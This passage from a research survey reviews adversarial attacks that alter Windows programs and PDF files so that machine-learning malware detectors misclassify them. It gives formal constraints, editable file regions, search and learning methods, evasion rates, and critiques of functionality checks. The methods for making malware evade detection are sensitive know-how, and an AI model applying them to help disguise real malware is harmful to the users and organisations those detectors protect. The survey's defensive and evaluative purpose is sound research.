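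The last constraint is robustness to preprocessing. Many detectors clean up an object before the classifier sees it, for instance by deleting code that can never run. If $\Lambda$ is the set of clean-up steps that the attacker expects, Pierazzi and colleagues require that

$$\mathbf{A}(\mathbf{T}(z)) = \mathbf{T}(z) \quad \text{for every } \mathbf{A} \in \Lambda$$

so that no step changes the altered object at all. This is stricter than an attacker needs. Suppose a spam filter converts every message to lower case before scoring it. A message with a single capital letter then violates the condition, although the conversion may do nothing to the evasion. It is enough for the attacker that the classifier still calls the cleaned-up copy benign.

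The constraints can also conflict. An attacker can safely preserve a program's function by adding only code that never runs, but a clean-up step may delete that code because it never runs, which also removes the features it added. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore had to put the added code behind conditions whose outcome is hard to work out without running the app.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

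To state what the attacker is looking for, Pierazzi and colleagues use an objective function. If $h_i(x)$ is the classifier's score for class $i$ and $t$ is the class that the attacker wants, then

$$f_t(x) = \max_{i \neq t} h_i(x) - h_t(x)$$

With two classes and "benign" as the target, this is the malicious score minus the benign score. The detector classifies the object as benign when $f_t$ is below zero. An attacker who wants a safety margin can aim for a value below $-\kappa$ instead, where $\kappa$ is the desired confidence. The full problem is

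$$\min_{\mathbf{T} \in \mathcal{T}} f_t(\varphi(\mathbf{T}(z))) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \begin{cases} [\![z]\!]^{\tau} = [\![\mathbf{T}(z)]\!]^{\tau} & \text{for every } \tau \in \Upsilon \\ \pi(\mathbf{T}(z)) = 1 & \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \\ \mathbf{A}(\mathbf{T}(z)) = \mathbf{T}(z) & \text{for every } \mathbf{A} \in \Lambda \end{cases}$$

$\Gamma$ denotes the four constraints together, and $\mathbf{T}(z) \models \Gamma$ means that the altered object satisfies all of them. Unlike in the standard image attack, the attacker searches over sequences of transformations instead of vectors, and there is no bound $\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$.

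Other researchers still measure the size of an attack, but they count the attacker's transformations. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022), Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues look for the shortest sequence of transformations that changes the detector's decision. Scano and colleagues cap the number of transformations, at 300 in their black-box experiments. This count differs from an l_0 bound on the features or bytes because appending 50,000 unused bytes can be a single transformation.

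### From a vector back to an object

According to Pierazzi and colleagues, two properties of the feature mapping $\varphi$ cause the inverse feature-mapping problem (the difficulty of finding a working object for a chosen vector).

Several objects can share one vector because extracting features discards information, as *REPLICANT* (2026) notes. For example, two apps that request the same permissions in a different order have the same vector if the features record only which permissions are requested. The attacker may therefore have several candidate objects for a chosen vector, some of which may not be malware. Other vectors match no object, such as one that marks the run ABC as present but the pair BC as absent, since any object containing ABC also contains BC. *Tarallo* (2025), which attacks detectors that read sequences of system calls, makes the same point about its own feature mapping.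 An attacker who has chosen such a vector has to settle for a different one.

The problem is milder when the mapping from objects to features is differentiable, even if nobody can invert it. Many images may produce the same internal features in an image network, but the attacker can trace the gradient back through the network to see how each pixel should change. Counting function calls and checking for a permission are not differentiable, because their results jump from one value to the next. Attackers can then either alter the object at random and learn from the score which alterations help, or use the classifier's gradient to rank features and look for transformations that produce roughly the changes they want.

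Many Android attacks take pieces of code from benign apps, record which features each piece has, and insert into the malware the pieces whose features lower the detector's score. *REPLICANT* describes this as the most established method. The attacker starts with real code and computes its features, so there is no need to invert the mapping from code to features.

### Side-effect features

An inserted piece of code often changes more than the feature the attacker wanted. A call to a system function needs valid parameters and may need other classes to be present. Two pieces of code may use the same name, so that one has to be renamed. Pierazzi and colleagues call the features that change only because the object has to satisfy the constraints side-effect features, and write them as a vector $\eta$. If the attacker wanted the change $\delta^*$, the altered object has the vector

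$$\varphi(\mathbf{T}(z)) = x + \delta^* + \eta$$

Nothing makes $\eta$ point in a useful direction. It can raise or lower the malicious score.

The small linear detector from the previous section gave a malicious app a score of 3.0, and each harmless feature the attacker added lowered the score by 0.4. Eight additions brought it to −0.2, below the threshold of 0. Suppose the harmless features all depend on the same library, and including that library turns on another feature with a weight of +0.3. The app needs only one copy of the library, so only the first addition turns on the extra feature.

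| Harmless additions | Score without the shared feature | Score with it | Evades? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.9 | no |
| 7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | no |
| 8 | −0.2 | 0.1 | only without it |
| 9 | −0.6 | −0.3 | yes |

The attacker needs a ninth addition. Testing each addition separately on the original app would make the attack look much weaker, because each would appear to lower the score by only 0.1, and eight would seem to leave it at 2.2. The same addition can also have different side effects in different apps. For example, an app that already contains the library gains no new feature from it. Pierazzi and colleagues note more generally that adding the same object to two different hosts can produce two different vectors $\eta$.

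They compare side effects to the step in projected gradient descent that moves a vector back to the nearest point inside the ball. Side effects move the vector back to one that a valid object has, which can undo the evasion. An attack that barely crosses the threshold is the most vulnerable to this. In the example, eight additions bring the score to −0.2, and the shared feature pushes it back above zero. Ten additions would bring it to −1.0, and the shared feature would raise it only to −0.7. If the attacker has found the lowest score that the feature-space constraints allow, side effects can only raise it or leave it unchanged, because no valid object can have a lower one.

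Researchers disagree about whether an attacker can predict $\eta$. Pierazzi and colleagues consider it generally infeasible to compute the exact effect in advance for software, so they estimate it by inserting each piece of code into a nearly empty app. Scano and colleagues found that these estimates were far too low. In the repaired version of the attack on DREBIN, the estimates averaged 5.0 changed features per app, but the finished apps averaged 20.7. The estimates left out features that the insertion tool added when it imported each piece of code's dependencies.

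Scano and colleagues avoid most side effects by making narrower changes, and record the remaining ones in a matrix $E$. Each column stands for one transformation and each row for one feature. An entry is 1 if the transformation adds the feature, −1 if it removes it and 0 if it does nothing. If $t$ is a list of ones and zeros marking the transformations in use, the new vector is

$$x' = x + \Pi_{\mathcal{X}}(Et)$$

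where the projection $\Pi_{\mathcal{X}}$ restores valid values. In the linear example, eight transformations would each add 1 to the shared feature, and the projection reduces the total of 8 to 1. The matrix also exposes changes that only look useful. In an example with three features, Scano and colleagues show that hiding the most incriminating feature of an app brings in another with an equal positive weight, so an attacker limited to one transformation should choose a different one.

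For DREBIN, they could fill in the matrix by matching text strings, which contradicts the claim that the side effects cannot be determined in advance even for this detector. But they chose transformations for which this would work and left out any that required hiding more than five components to switch off one feature. They agree that nobody can feasibly predict the dependencies that come with large pieces of borrowed code.

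### When does an attack exist?

The four constraints $\Gamma$ on objects imply a set of constraints $\Omega$ on vectors, such as the separate limits for features that the attacker can add but not remove. A constraint on objects has no counterpart in $\Omega$ if the features do not record the property it restricts. For example, a limit on file size does not restrict the feature vectors of a detector that ignores file size.

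Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a successful attack on the real object requires a successful attack on its vector under $\Omega$:

$$\text{there is a } \delta^* \models \Omega \text{ with } f_t(x + \delta^*) < 0$$

The proof assumes that no such $\delta^*$ exists but that some valid sequence $\mathbf{T}$ evades the detector. Each transformation in $\mathbf{T}$ changes the vector, and these changes sum to a perturbation $\delta^\dagger$. Since $\mathbf{T}$ satisfies $\Gamma$, and $\Gamma$ is at least as strict as $\Omega$, $\delta^\dagger$ satisfies $\Omega$ too. It also evades the detector, which contradicts the assumption that no such $\delta^*$ exists.

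This necessary condition lets the defender rule out some attacks without building an app. If the malicious app in the linear example lacked only seven harmless features, adding all of them would give a score of 0.2. No vector within the constraints would evade the detector, so additions alone would fail. This conclusion is reliable only if $\Omega$ allows every change the attacker can make. In theory $\Omega$ follows from $\Gamma$, but in practice a researcher has to specify it, and one who forgets that the attacker can also remove debugging information may declare a detector safe when it is not.

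The second theorem gives a sufficient condition. An attack on the object certainly exists if an attack on the vector exists and, in addition,

$$\text{for every } \delta \models \Omega \text{ there is a } \mathbf{T} \text{ with } \mathbf{T}(z) \models \Gamma \text{ and } \varphi(\mathbf{T}(z)) = x + \delta$$

The condition is that, for every permitted change to the vector, some valid sequence of transformations produces exactly that change. The attacker can then pick the change $\delta^*$ that evades and apply the matching sequence. Pierazzi and colleagues construct the sequence one feature at a time, from transformations that each set a single feature to any value without changing the others. A sequence for $\delta^*$ alone would be enough, but they require one for every permitted change because the attacker may not know the particular sequence that produces $\delta^*$.

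Image attacks come close to this ideal, since an attacker can change any pixel independently. Attacks on software rarely do, because adding one feature often adds others as a side effect. In the linear example, constraints that allow each feature to be added on its own permit a vector with eight harmless additions and no shared feature, but no app has that vector. The condition therefore fails, yet nine additions still evade the detector, so a defender cannot conclude from the failure that the detector is safe.

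The condition may still hold for some of the features. Pierazzi and colleagues add a corollary for this case, in which an attacker can restrict the search to those features and treat them much like pixels. The lines that Grosse and colleagues added to Android manifests come close to meeting the condition, because each was chosen to switch on one feature.

Between the two conditions, an attack may or may not exist. Rullo (2026), in *Phantomware*, describes the gap in terms of sets. For a malware sample $m$ and a detector $D$, let $\mathcal{V}(m)$ be all variants that keep the function of $m$. The evading ones form the set

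$$\mathcal{E}(m, D) = \{m' \in \mathcal{V}(m) \mid D(m') = \text{benign}\}$$

This set can be empty, in which case every attack on that sample fails. A detector that flags every file is a trivial example, though it would be useless in practice. Rullo also points out that when evading variants exist, no fixed number of attempts is enough to find one for every sample, detector and attack. The argument shows that attacks can fail but not how often they do, and it gives a defender no way to recognise an empty set. Because $\mathcal{V}(m)$ can be infinite, even a long search that finds no evading variant may have stopped too early.

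### What other definitions let in and leave out

Some researchers define the permitted changes through features, distances, cost functions or a fixed list of actions instead of working with real objects. Each of these definitions can permit changes that break the object and exclude changes that an attacker could make.

| Definition | Wrongly permits | Wrongly excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on single features | the run ABC without the pair BC | changing a feature marked as fixed, by an attacker with the source code |
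| Relations between features | vectors that satisfy every listed relation but belong to no working program | valid changes, if a relation is stricter than real files require |
| Edit distance | one byte inserted at the front of a Windows program | 50,000 unused bytes appended to it |
| Attacker cost | cheap changes that break the program | changes that the defender has priced too high |
| Finite list of actions | a listed action that breaks this particular program | any method missing from the list |
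| Passing a test suite | damage that no test triggers | working programs that the test equipment cannot handle |

Feature-space constraints are the closest substitute for working with real objects. A constrained feature-space attack alters the vector directly but accepts only vectors that satisfy the constraints $\Omega$. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) introduced a general language for writing such constraints. It covers bounds on single features and relations between several. A separate list marks immutable features, which the attacker cannot change. In the paper's malware data, for example, one feature is the total number of functions a program imports, and many yes/no features each record whether it imports a particular function. The number of "yes" values cannot exceed the total.

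The language can also express a side effect that the researcher already knows about. In the linear example, the researcher only needs to require that the shared feature be at least as large as the increase in any harmless feature. A vector with eight new harmless features and no shared feature then violates the constraints, and the attack correctly makes nine additions.

Simonetto and colleagues steer the search by turning each constraint into a penalty that is zero when the vector satisfies it. For the rule $a \le b$, the penalty is $\max(0, a - b)$, so a vector with a count of 12 for particular imports but only 10 for all imports has a penalty of 2. One of their two attacks uses projected gradient descent and subtracts the penalties from the loss it maximizes. The other, MoEvA2, is a genetic algorithm that combines and mutates a population of altered vectors, then selects those with a low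 malicious score, a small distance from the original and a low penalty.

Simonetto and colleagues tested MoEvA2 on a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, using 1,308 malware samples that the classifier had detected. An existing attack that ignored the constraints fooled the classifier on 52% of the samples, but none of the resulting vectors satisfied the constraints. MoEvA2 found vectors that satisfied the constraints and evaded detection for 39.3%. On loan applications and network traffic, they also tried running projected gradient descent first and then using a mathematical solver to find a nearby vector that satisfied the constraints, but none of the repaired vectors fooled the classifier. The search therefore has to include the constraints, just as it has to account for side effects that could undo an attack.

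The malware result is limited evidence about real programs for two reasons. First, Simonetto and colleagues still imposed an l_2 bound to keep the changes hard to notice, so the 39.3% excludes any larger change that would have worked. Second, MoEvA2 produces vectors, not programs. The malware constraints consist of 88 immutable features and seven relations, and a vector can satisfy all of them without belonging to a program that runs. Dyrmishi and colleagues, several of whom worked on both papers, point out that unless the constraints capture every requirement of the domain, some permitted vectors cannot occur in reality. In their later experiments, they class a constrained attack on network traffic as realistic, but for malware they give that label only to an attack that alters the program files, not to MoEvA2.

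Researchers usually accept this weakness for the sake of speed. Dyrmishi and colleagues measured 0.002 seconds per altered example for unconstrained projected gradient descent on malware features, 36 seconds for MoEvA2, which respects the constraints, and 45.3 seconds for the attack on real files. Most of the speed advantage therefore disappeared once the search had to respect the constraints. The constrained attack still lets researchers avoid handling live malware, and they can adapt it to another domain by writing a new list of rules, whereas transformations for Windows programs cannot be used on loan applications.

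Relations between features are also the constraints that researchers most often omit. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of attacks on data in rows and columns, found 28 studies that dealt with them, fewer than for either of the other two kinds of constraint it examined. It suggests that their complexity is the reason. It also warns that incomplete or badly specified constraints can let in invalid examples or narrow the search too much.

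Edit distance does not depend on a list of features, and it handles inserted bytes better than l_p distance does, which is why some robustness certificates use it. But it still measures only the size of a change, and adding the single word "not" can reverse a message's meaning. In their summary of an attack on text, Pierazzi and colleagues list a short edit distance under plausibility, along with a user study, and treat the preservation of meaning separately.

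Assigning a cost to each change can distinguish a large, easy change from a small, hard one. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) mentions a proposal to weigh the cost of changing each feature against the benefit, an idea close to Lowd and Meek's weights for spam. But these costs don't show whether the malware still works. If removing a feature that the malware needs cost no more than adding a harmless one, the lowest-cost evasion in the linear example would be a program that does no harm, so the researcher still has to forbid such removals separately. Costs also differ between attackers, since only some have the source code.

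Most attack software represents permitted changes as a finite list of actions. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) requires that the perturbation come from a discrete action space $S(x)$ and that the altered program have the same semantics as the original. The second requirement would be unnecessary if every action preserved function on every program. However, Scano and colleagues found two apps that stopped working after they were unpacked and repacked with no changes, because the apps contained protection against repackaging. Whether an action belongs on the list therefore depends on the file.

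A list also leaves out any change its author did not think of. For this reason, Pierazzi and colleagues avoided a fixed list of code changes and took code from whichever benign apps were available, so more apps give them more transformations. The omission matters most to a defender whose detector withstands everything on the list. Gimenez and colleagues define a robust detector as one that keeps flagging a program after any sequence of transformations in $M$. They state that their guarantee holds only if the defender updates $M$ as attackers learn new methods.

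## How are Windows programs and PDF files altered, and how often do they evade detection?

How Windows starts a program mostly determines which changes are permitted. The loader, a part of the operating system, reads the headers at the front of the file, copies the sections they list into memory, and starts the code at the address they give. Bytes that neither the loader nor the program reads can take any value, but a static detector may still compute features from them.

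### What can change in a Windows program

Some of these bytes are left over from MS-DOS, the operating system that preceded Windows. Every Windows program begins with an MS-DOS header and a few instructions that print an error message if the program is run in MS-DOS. According to *Adversarial EXEmples*, modern Windows needs only two values from the DOS header: the signature in its first two bytes and a pointer to the main header. An attacker can overwrite the rest.

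Other unused bytes come from alignment. A program's code and data are stored in blocks called sections, and each section must start at a multiple of a fixed size, so zeros often fill the gaps between sections. A file can also have an overlay, which is data after the last section that the loader does not copy into memory. An attacker can write into the gaps or extend the overlay.

*Adversarial EXEmples* introduces two attacks that create more room in a file for an attacker to use. Extend enlarges the DOS header, and Shift moves the first section later in the file to leave a gap before it. An attacker can also add a whole new section, but this requires a new entry in the file's table of sections, and some files have no free space for one.

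Attackers can change header fields that only describe the program, because this does not affect how it runs. *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (Kozák, Jureček and colleagues, 2023) changes the date stamp, renames sections, removes debugging information and digital signatures, and clears the checksum, which is used to validate files such as drivers.

Changes to the code itself need more care. A processor can set a register to zero by loading the number 0 or by subtracting the register from itself, so an attacker can replace one instruction with the other. But the subtraction also changes the processor's status flags, so the swap is safe only if no later instruction depends on their old values. An attacker can also add calls to functions that don't affect what the program does.

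An attacker who changes only the parts of a file that don't affect execution doesn't have to test every file, but *Adversarial EXEmples* notes that this gives the attacker less influence over the detector. Extend and Shift are meant to increase that influence without requiring the tests.

### Using the gradient to choose bytes

A white-box attacker can use the gradient to choose new values for the editable bytes. MalConv, the network that reads raw bytes, represents each byte as eight numbers. The gradient measures how the score changes with those numbers, but only 256 combinations of them correspond to real bytes. So the attacker can use the gradient to estimate how much each possible byte would change the score, then pick the one expected to lower it most.

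Suppose a simpler detector represents each byte as two numbers. The byte at an editable position is (0, 0), and the gradient of the malicious score there is (−2, 1). Replacing it with a byte represented as (1, 0) should change the score by −2, one represented as (1, 1) by −1, and one represented as (0, 2) by +2. The attacker picks the first, which should lower the score most. The attack never changes bytes at positions that aren't editable, however strongly they affect the score. It then recomputes the gradient and repeats, because the estimate is accurate only for small changes in these numbers, and replacing a byte can change them a lot.

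Early attacks of this kind had high success rates against MalConv. A review by Kozák and colleagues lists a 2018 attack that edited only the overlay and reached 60% evasion while modifying less than 1% of the bytes. Another, by Kreuk and colleagues, also used gaps inside the file and reached 99%. Demetrio and colleagues later achieved more than 86% evasion by modifying only the DOS header.

MalConv is an easy target partly because it keeps each filter's strongest response, wherever in the file it occurs. Injected bytes can therefore work from any position if they produce a stronger response than the program's own content. *Adversarial EXEmples* compares MalConv with a deeper network, designed by Johns and by Coull and colleagues, that retains information about where features occur. All the attacks worked well against MalConv, but only the ones that move content worked well against the deeper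 network. Training one version of that network on more than ten times as many samples as another made little difference.

Against most of the detectors, the new attacks needed to change only about 2% of the input bytes. This figure probably excludes the bytes that Extend and Shift move, since those may make up most of the file.

### One change for many files

The attacks described so far compute a new change for every file. In *Realizable Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Malware*, Labaca-Castro, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021) looked for universal perturbations, single changes that make a detector misclassify many files. The researchers had in mind criminals who sell malware as a service and could spread the cost of finding one change over all their customers.

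Such changes exist for a linear detector because its gradient is the list of its weights, which is the same for every file. The best features to add are therefore those with the most negative weights. This choice differs between files only when some of them already have these features, which Labaca-Castro and colleagues found to be rare in malware.

The Windows experiment used 34,995 malicious and 19,696 benign programs, each described by 22,761 yes/no features that record which system functions it calls. A linear classifier and a neural network were trained on these features, and the attacker could then add up to 20 of them to a program, or 0.09% of the total. Both classifiers misclassified more than 95% of the malware, whether the attacker used one change for all files or a separate change for each.

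These changes were made to feature vectors, and the attacker had full knowledge of the classifiers. Labaca-Castro and colleagues also chose the universal features by averaging gradients over the same test-set malware on which they measured the attack. The neural network result therefore does not show how well the change would work on new malware. To attack real files, they searched greedily for a short sequence of transformations that works on many programs.

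### Searching with queries

A black-box attacker can run a genetic search like MoEvA2's on the files themselves, combining and mutating altered files and keeping the most promising ones.

Demetrio and colleagues' attack with benign content searches for variants that minimize the sum of the detector's score and a penalty on file growth, so the weight of the penalty affects which variants it selects. Suppose one variant scores 0.30 after adding 40 kilobytes and another scores 0.25 after adding 400. With a penalty of 0.001 per kilobyte, the totals are 0.34 and 0.65, so the smaller file ranks better. With a penalty of 0.0001, the totals are 0.304 and 0.29, so the larger file ranks better. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) ran a version of this attack that adds sections, and the files grew by more than 1,000% on average in one of their two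 collections.

Xu and colleagues (2016) used genetic search to alter malicious PDF files. A PDF document is a tree of objects such as pages, fonts, images and scripts. As Song and colleagues describe it, the attack inserts, deletes and replaces objects in this tree and uses the detector's confidence to choose which variants to keep. It does not combine variants. When a sequence of changes succeeds, the attack saves it, including the inserted content, and tries it on the next file.

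Deleting objects from a PDF file is riskier than appending unused bytes, because the deleted objects may contain the harmful code. A search that rewards only a low malicious score would favour such deletions, so an attack needs a separate check that the altered file still does harm.

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent changes a file one step at a time and receives a reward if the file evades detection. Over many files it learns a policy, a rule for choosing the next change. Anderson and colleagues introduced this approach for Windows malware in 2018. Košťál and Jureček report that their agent evaded the target detector 10% to 24% of the time, depending on the dataset, only about 2 percentage points more often than choosing changes at random.

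Kozák and colleagues found a clearer benefit from learning. They attacked EMBER's detector, a set of decision trees that uses 2,381 hand-designed features, with agents that received only its labels. They trained the agents on 4,000 malicious files, chose settings on another 1,000 and tested on 2,000 more. The best agent evaded detection for 53.8% of the test files that the detector had originally flagged, compared with 36.9% for random choice from the same ten changes. The agent had reached 90.4% on the files used to choose its settings, and Kozák and colleagues suspect overfitting, meaning that it had learned peculiarities of the earlier files.

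Song and colleagues use a simpler form of learning in MAB-Malware. They observed that most changes to a Windows program can be made in any order, so an agent does not need to plan a sequence. They treat choosing changes as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which each pair of an action and its content, such as adding a section with particular bytes in it, has an unknown chance of success. The attacker has to balance reusing pairs that have worked before against trying new ones.

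The method keeps a probability distribution over the success rate of each pair. If one pair has worked in 3 of 10 attempts and another in 1 of 2, and all rates seemed equally likely at the start, the expected rates are 33% and 50%. The method draws a random value from each distribution and tries the pair with the higher value. The second pair has the wider distribution because it has been tried less often, so its value will sometimes be very low and the method will try the first pair instead.

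When a file evades detection, the system removes the changes that were not needed and gives credit only to those that remain. It then checks whether the reduced file still behaves as before, and returns the original to the queue if it does not. Song and colleagues found that one or two changes were usually enough, and conclude that trivial changes to a file can defeat the static classifiers in commercial antivirus products.

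Song and colleagues tested the attack on 5,000 malicious programs. According to the review by Kozák and colleagues, it evaded the EMBER detector for 74.4% of them and MalConv for 97.7%. Kozák and colleagues also ran the software on their own test files, where it evaded EMBER's detector 76.1% of the time, compared with 53.8% for their own agent.

### Added functions and system calls

Newer detectors build a program's function call graph, in which each function is a node and each call is a link, and pass it to a graph neural network. Rearranging the file's unused bytes doesn't change this graph.

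*PhantomCall* (2026) describes an attack that adds dummy functions to a Windows program. The attack redirects one of the program's internal calls through new code, which makes the original call, then calls several dummy functions, and then returns to the program. The dummy functions run but leave the program's registers and memory unchanged. A search guided by the detector's scores is used to choose where to insert them and which harmless instructions to put inside.

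The attack was tested on malware collected in 2025. One target, MalGraph, analyzes the call graph and the instructions inside each function. The attack evaded MalGraph for about 97% of detected files, and most of these needed a change at only one call. The best earlier attack in the comparison, which altered the structure inside functions but added nothing to the call graph, had a 91% evasion rate at a strict detection threshold and 82% at a looser one.

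The difference was much larger for SAFE+GNN, a detector that relies entirely on the call graph. The earlier attack succeeded on less than 2% of files, and the new one on 97.4% at the strict threshold and 85% at the looser one. The new attack inserted thousands of dummy functions at each altered call, which increased file size by a median of 5% and 16.5% at the two thresholds, respectively.

Adding many functions helps the attacker because SAFE+GNN averages its description of a program over all functions. Suppose a program has 200 functions with an average value of 0.8 on some feature that the detector associates with malware. If the attacker adds 2,800 functions with a value of 0.1, the average falls to about 0.15, although every original function is still there. When *PhantomCall* redirected the same calls without adding any functions, the success rate at the strict threshold fell from 97.4%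 to 0.9%.

*Tarallo* attacks detectors that read the system calls a program makes as it runs. It adds calls to the recorded sequence, using the gradient to find the position that affects the detector most and then selecting a harmless call that moves the score toward benign. On one malware dataset, it needed 27 extra calls on average to change the detector's decision, compared with 202 for an attack that Rosenberg and colleagues published in 2018.

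These counts come from altered sequences, but a real program may behave differently each time it runs. A call inserted to break up the sequence from one run can therefore end up in the wrong place in the next. To handle this, *Tarallo* lets the attacker either plan the attack on the longest of several recorded runs or look for insertions that work on all of them at once.

When the altered programs ran again, 57% to 99% of the runs evaded a detector that the attacker fully knew. The highest rate, 72 of 73 runs, came from the tightest limits on the number and variety of added calls. Those 73 runs represent about 15 programs if each ran five times. With the loosest limits, the two strategies evaded detection in 57% and 65% of runs, with well over a thousand runs for each strategy.

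Between 47% and 63% of runs evaded a second detector that the attacker did not know. At its recommended threshold, which wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless programs, this detector missed the original malware. The experiment therefore used lower thresholds, at which the detector wrongly flagged between 10% and 32.5% of harmless programs.

### From research models to antivirus products

Attacks that evade a research model do not reliably evade commercial antivirus software. When Song and colleagues attacked three commercial products directly, they evaded the products' static classifiers for 32% to 48% of samples. Attacks built on one machine-learning model worked on another more than 80% of the time, but fewer than 7% transferred between the models and the commercial products.

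Kozák and colleagues altered files to evade EMBER's detector, then submitted them to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many antivirus engines. On average, 2.3% of their trained agent's files evaded each of eight leading products, as did 2.6% of the files from Song and colleagues' software. Randomly changed files evaded the products more often, with an average of 11.7% and a range of 2% to 34%. Anderson and colleagues had seen the same pattern. Košťál and Jureček report that Anderson and colleagues' trained agent lowered the median number of engines that flagged a file from 54 of 65 to 26, while random changes lowered it to 16. An agent trained on one detector seems to learn weaknesses specific to that detector.

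The genetic attack that injects benign content reduced the average number of VirusTotal detections from 46.6 to 34.5 for a sample of 200 files. In its developers' tests, a later system called MalwareTotal evaded two commercial products for 92.6% and 98.5% of files, compared with 17.3% and 14.9% for the genetic attack.

Košťál and Jureček adapted MalwareTotal and ran it along with four other attack programs. They found that some antivirus engines were highly vulnerable, but most of the leading products resisted the attacks. The engines on VirusTotal may run with different settings from the installed products, for instance without dynamic analysis in the cloud, so these results may not match what a user's computer would detect.

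Results also depend on the age of the detector. EMBER's 2018 model flagged 42.1% of the original malware in one of Košťál and Jureček's collections, while the newer EMBER2024 model flagged 97.6%. The attack programs had relatively little success against the newer model.

### Do the altered programs still work?

Researchers often assume that a change preserves a program's function because of where in the file they make it. Kozák and colleagues list eleven earlier attacks and mark seven as not empirically checked for preserved function. One attack that was checked used a language model trained on the bytes of benign programs to generate similar bytes, then appended them to malware. On average, 73.2% of the altered files evaded MalConv.

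Kozák and colleagues tested each kind of change separately on 100 benign programs. They ran the original and altered versions three times each in a sandbox, a closed environment that records behaviour, and compared the system calls, processes and recognised patterns of activity. They used benign programs because malware may detect the sandbox and change its behaviour. The tests covered their own software and three published attack programs, though not every program could make every kind of change.

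| Change | Valid files out of 100, least reliable software | Valid files out of 100, most reliable software |
|---|---|---|
| Append bytes to the end of the file | 99 | 100 |
| Rename a section | 89 | 100 |
| Add a section | 4 | 98 |
| Append bytes to an existing section | 8 | 99 |
| Remove the digital signature | 22 | 91 |
| Add an imported function | 20 | 66 |

The file format permits all of these changes, so the wide range for added sections must come mostly from the software that makes them. Kozák and colleagues observed that one widely used library can make unnecessary changes to other parts of the file. As a result, even a change that the format permits can break most programs.

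Adding an imported function failed for at least a third of the files, even with the best software. Each feature that the universal perturbations added on Windows represented a call to a system function, so a real attacker who added these functions through the import table might break many programs.

The validity test compares behaviour after only one change, but an attack may apply up to 50. If each change left 98% of files intact and failures were independent, only 82% would survive ten changes. The same files may fail repeatedly, which would make the loss smaller. The published procedure is also lenient, because it requires two matches but counts them across all three runs, so a single kind of behaviour that matches in two runs would be enough.

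Tests on benign programs may also miss problems that are common in malware. For MalConv and MalGraph, *PhantomCall* attributes most of the attack's failures to malware that keeps data in the overlay, a part of the file that the loader ignores. When the attack inserts a section, the overlay moves, and a program that looks for its data at the old position no longer finds it.

*PhantomCall* checked altered malware by running each original twice and the altered version once, then comparing the sequences of system calls. It measured the distance between two runs as the edit distance divided by the length of the longer sequence. An altered program passed if its distance from the original was below the 99.5th percentile of distances between two runs of the same original. Of 1,706 altered programs, 147 failed.

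The success rates in the attack's main results do not take these failures into account. Multiplying each rate by the share of tested files that kept their behaviour gives a rough correction:

| Detector | False alarms allowed | Evaded detection | Kept behaviour, of those tested | Evaded and kept behaviour (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 0.1% | 100% | 86.3% | 86% |
| MalConv | 1% | 99.5% | 87.0% | 87% |
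| MalGraph | 0.1% | 96.8% | 90.0% | 87% |
| MalGraph | 1% | 96.9% | 93.0% | 90% |
| SAFE+GNN | 0.1% | 97.4% | 93.7% | 91% |
| SAFE+GNN | 1% | 85.0% | 97.0% | 82% |

The attack remains highly effective after the correction, but the correction depends on a lenient threshold. Only one or two of 300 originals can have runs that differ by more than this threshold, so a few programs with very erratic behaviour could raise it for all the others and let some damaged files pass.

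*Tarallo* reports that 89% of its altered programs kept their behaviour, and calls this a lower bound because some apparent failures may be ordinary variation between runs. Each program ran five times before the attack and five times after, and passed if every system call that appeared in all five original runs also appeared in at least one run of the altered version.

This comparison can also overstate the share of malware that still works, because it ignores the order of the calls and can pass a program that works in only one of its five altered runs. The 89% is therefore not a strict lower bound on that share.

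Rosenberg and colleagues reported in 2018 that all of their modified programs still worked as intended. Their attack placed a wrapper between the malware and the system libraries, while Tarallo edits the program's own code, which leaves more room for errors. *Tarallo* also notes that earlier studies did not run the original and modified versions repeatedly. The difference between Tarallo's 89% and Rosenberg's 100% may therefore come from the test, the attack or both.

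### How exclusions change the success rate

A sandbox can confirm that an altered program still behaves like the original only if the original is active in the sandbox, so *PhantomCall* checked only programs whose original made at least 20 system calls in both runs. At the strict threshold, all 559 originally detected programs evaded MalConv after the attack, but only 211 met this condition. Of these, 182 kept their behaviour and 29 did not.

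The success rate with confirmed function is then 182 of 211, or 86%, excluding the other 348 programs. If those programs count as failures, it is 182 of 559, or 33%. If they all still worked, it would be 530 of 559, or 95%. The table above uses the 86% figure, which assumes that programs with little recorded activity break as often as the rest. Nobody has tested that assumption here, and those programs could break more or less often.

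The detection threshold affects how many programs the attack is tested on. MalConv flagged 3,662 programs at the looser threshold but only 559 from the same collection at the strict one, so the strict threshold missed at least 3,103 malicious programs before any were altered. The 100% attack success rate on those 559 is correct, but it applies to a detector that already missed most of the malware. *PhantomCall* also excludes packed programs, whose contents a tool has compressed or encrypted, so its rates apply only to unpacked malware.

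The dataset of Košťál and Jureček shows the opposite problem, in which files that were never detected can enter the count. In the collection labelled by malware family, EMBER had flagged 18,750 of the original files and missed an altered version of 18,441 of these, which is a success rate of 98.4% for the attack. In the finished dataset, EMBER missed 92.5% of all files, but it had already missed 57.9% of the originals, so the 92.5% figure describes the dataset correctly but would be a poor measure of the attack. In 3,001 cases, the alteration caused EMBER to flag a malicious file that it had missed before.

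Labaca-Castro and colleagues evaluate universal perturbations by counting every malicious file that the detector misses after the change, including files it missed from the start. Their rates of more than 95% are therefore not directly comparable with rates that count only originally detected files.

The 98.4% also comes from several attacks combined. Košťál and Jureček ran five attack programs in six configurations and generally kept the altered version with the lowest EMBER score, so the rate may be higher than any single program achieved. In their second collection, labelled by type of malware, the same procedure succeeded for 92.2% of detected files.

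Košťál and Jureček did not test whether the altered files still worked. One of the attack programs returned the same output for different input files, 332 times in the first collection and 2,143 times in the second. They rejected these files because a single output cannot preserve the function of several different programs. Other broken files would be harder to notice without running them, and the reported evasion rates include any such files as successes.

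## Do altered Android apps evade detection and still work?

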